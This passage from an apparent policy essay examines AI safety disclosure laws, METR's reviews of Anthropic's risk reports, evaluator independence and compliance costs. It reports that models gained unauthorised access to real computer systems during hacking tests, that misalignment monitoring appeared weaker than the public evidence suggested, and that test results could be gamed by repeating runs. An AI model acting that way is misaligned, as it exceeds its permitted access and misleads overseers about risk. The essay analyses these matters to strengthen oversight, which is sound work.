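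SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them an incentive to make vague promises instead of precise ones. Many companies had dropped numerical testing triggers from their policies by December 2025, a few weeks before the law took effect. The timing is consistent with this incentive, but the companies had other reasons, including the lack of a good way to measure effective compute.

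In Europe, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The full safety reports under the EU code go to the AI Office and are mostly not published, so the public can't tell whether they have become more thorough. The office could compare them and publish the comparison without publishing the reports.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was candid, but the company wrote it under its own policy. The report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off in conversations with contractors for 11 months, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) called this the most serious thing in the report. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend) from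 "very low" in February to "low". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company revealed much that it didn't have to.

That report was fuller and more worrying than its predecessor, and it appeared in SB 53's first year. Supporters of legal duties could credit regulatory pressure, and opponents could call the report proof that companies will be candid without being forced, but one company's report isn't enough to decide between them.

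### Disclosure laws in other industries

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found no evidence that Los Angeles County's restaurant grades, the usual example of a disclosure law that worked, reduced food-borne illness. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) had estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for such illness by 20%, but the effect disappeared when the later study used better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades began, so illness was going to fall anyway. Other southern counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

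The evidence on drinking water is better. A US law requires water suppliers to report every year on contaminants and violations, and the larger suppliers must send the report directly to customers. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003 and found that the rule led the larger suppliers to cut total violations by 30% to 44% and more severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

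Suppliers could also game the tests. Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009) found in *Sampling Out* that some Massachusetts water systems avoided violations by taking more samples than the law required, since a bad result counts for less among many good ones. An AI publisher could similarly repeat a test until the average looked reassuring, which is a good reason to log every run.

A study of American mines comes closest to isolating the effect of format. Since 2010, mine owners that file reports with the US securities regulator have had to include their safety records. Those records were already public, so the law changed only where people would see them. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these mines with mines whose owners don't file such reports. Safety citations fell by 11% and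 injuries by 13%, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. Investors seem to have taken notice of the figures once they were in a document they already read.

The water and mining laws had two advantages that AI laws lack. A water violation or a mining injury means roughly the same thing at every site, whereas a hacking score depends on the tools, attempts and elicitation used. Officials also had some independent information, since federal inspectors issue the citations in mines. These results therefore support a duty to report facts, such as the snapshot tested and the number of serious incidents, more strongly than a duty on publishers to report their own judgement that a model is safe.

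### What METR could confirm

METR's review of 20 October 2026 shows how much an outsider can learn by reading a publisher's report. Jurkovic and colleagues examined the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic based its case on eight main claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

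The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They thought this mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough to prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect higher risk.

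They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the evidence, if accurate, supported the conclusion, but they couldn't confirm that it was accurate. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever the reason for leaving those examples out, the omission made the company's monitoring look better.

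Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any of it, but did neither. METR made some minor changes after feedback from the company, without altering its conclusions. An unused veto still influences a reviewer who knows about it, so a legal duty shouldn't give publishers one.

The November assessment of AI-driven research gave readers a better-informed judgement than the October one, but they had to take more of it on trust. METR had far more access and could tell readers whenever a redaction affected its findings. But Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence from readers, telling METR that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

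Cotra (2026), writing for herself rather than for METR, had warned about this six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could easily verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. In her view, the science therefore doesn't yet support talk of "auditing", and safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Her argument supports publishing more of the evidence, but some of it would help rivals or attackers. A law could at least require reviewers to state whether each conclusion rests on published, described or withheld evidence.

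Outside review can also lead a company to examine itself more closely. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

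Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic, not METR, discovered the fourth incident, but it might not have done so if it hadn't had to hand over its records. The episode also shows a limit of incident-reporting laws. California's 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so it would not have shortened the seven months this one went unnoticed.

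### Who is able to check

Outside evaluators have usually had little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In that time, an evaluator can run existing tests but can do little to design new ones or investigate odd results.

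The EU code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what counts as appropriate. Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors suggest three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability of each token, and substantial technical information. White-box access lets the evaluator fine-tune the model and examine its internal workings.

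They suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update and that a large jump in ability might justify white-box access. In the invented example of Model M, May's fine-tuning might need only black-box access. The release of M-2's weights in July is a strong case for white-box access, since anyone who downloads the weights will have it the next day.

There may not be enough people for this work. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If all six companies in the White House accord wanted a team that size by their 31 December deadline, they would need 36 people with rare skills. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours assessing a whole company periodically over assessing each model at its release. That would let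 scarce evaluators cover more models, but someone would still have to record which snapshot each test applied to.

The accord doesn't say which assessors count as qualified or independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the problem is real. An assessor who helped design a company's controls could later judge their own work.

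Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Besides METR, it names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to sell services built on Claude. The partnership may account for too little of Accenture's revenue to matter, but evaluators should have to disclose such ties in every report.

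METR's independence is disputed too. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

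The point about authority is the strongest. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiner. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings, yet it decides whether a passage falls into a category that it may redact. The record on independence is mixed. METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said the company had plausibly crossed a threshold it reported not reaching. But METR has also agreed with the company's overall verdict in each of its three reviews of the 2026 risk reports. An honest reviewer would agree if the verdicts were right, so agreement alone doesn't show whether METR is independent.

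METR says in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it has not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. A statute could supply what METR lacks by guaranteeing access, letting an agency rule on disputed redactions and paying evaluators from a common fund. Anthropic plans to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to support embedded evaluators.

### What compliance costs

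Automated tests are cheap by industry standards. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model and less than $2 for each of 21,730 runs. Newer models may use far more computing on hard tasks, but even if testing cost a hundred times as much, it would be a small part of the cost of building a frontier model.

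Tests with human experts cost more. Anthropic's crop-disease trial for Mythos 5 took its 12 participants 192 hours in total. At an assumed $200 an hour, that comes to $38,400 before preparation and grading. A trial ten times larger would cost about $384,000 and give much more reliable results, though recruiting 120 suitable specialists might be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

A permanent team of evaluators would probably be the largest direct cost. If six people each cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, the team would cost $9 million over the 36 months that the FRONTIER Act uses to classify developers. The table compares that total with the minimum spending and revenue for each of the bill's upper tiers.

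| Tier | Minimum AI spending | Team's cost as a share of spending | Minimum revenue | Team's cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large developer | $10 billion | 0.09% | $5 billion | 0.18% |
| Large developer | $1 billion | 0.9% | $50 million | 18% |

The figures support the bill's decision to require licensed verifiers only in the top tier. A company at the bottom of the large tier could pay for such a team with investors' money, but not comfortably from its sales. A yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework would be much cheaper.

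Delay may burden a large publisher more than fees do. Some outside assessments last more than 20 business days, or four weeks. Claude Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5 by about five months, and a four-week wait would take up almost a fifth of that interval. The publisher could shorten the wait by giving evaluators an early snapshot of the model, but then it would have to show that the results still applied to the final version.

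More access also brings security risks, because an evaluator could leak a way around a filter or take know-how to a rival. Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors think publishers can probably manage these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts, secure document rooms and records of who opened which file. Those measures take staff time, which is another reason to reserve the deepest access for the most important changes.

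### A comparison that would show whether a mandate works

The restaurant study shows why simply comparing AI reports from before and after a law could mislead. Reports might improve for other reasons, such as models becoming more dangerous or customers starting to ask questions. A better study would compare changes in the items the law requires with changes in optional items, which would serve as a control. Under SB 53, for example, large developers must report the role of outside evaluators, but not which model snapshot was tested or how its capabilities were elicited.

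Researchers could grade reports from 2025 and 2026 on both kinds of item, without knowing the date of each report. The estimated effect would be

effect = change in required items − change in other items

Suppose publishers adequately disclosed 40% of the required items before the law and 70% after it, while disclosure of optional items rose from 35% to 45%. The estimated effect of the law would be 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. This would be too high if publishers had neglected the optional items to complete the required ones, and too low if the law had encouraged openness generally. Smaller developers, which have fewer duties under SB 53, would provide a second control. There are only a dozen or so large publishers, so researchers should report each company's results as well as the average.

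Fuller reports could still be wrong. To check them, an agency could choose a random sample each year and pay an outside team to repeat the main tests on the same model snapshots, trying hard to draw out each model's full abilities. If the gap between published and repeated scores narrowed after the law took effect, and narrowed less for publishers the law didn't cover, the law would have made reports more accurate. Publishers would have to keep old snapshots available to testers, including some from before the law.

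The agency should also record how long each serious problem went unnoticed, because the number of reported incidents could rise simply because companies search harder. The fourth Anthropic incident went unnoticed for about seven months. If the typical delay fell while companies searched at least as hard, that would be good evidence that a duty was protecting people. New York's law will be a poor test when it takes effect in January, because the companies it covers already report in California. The FRONTIER Act would be a better test, because nobody has yet had to work under licensed verifiers. Researchers would need to collect the baseline before it became law.
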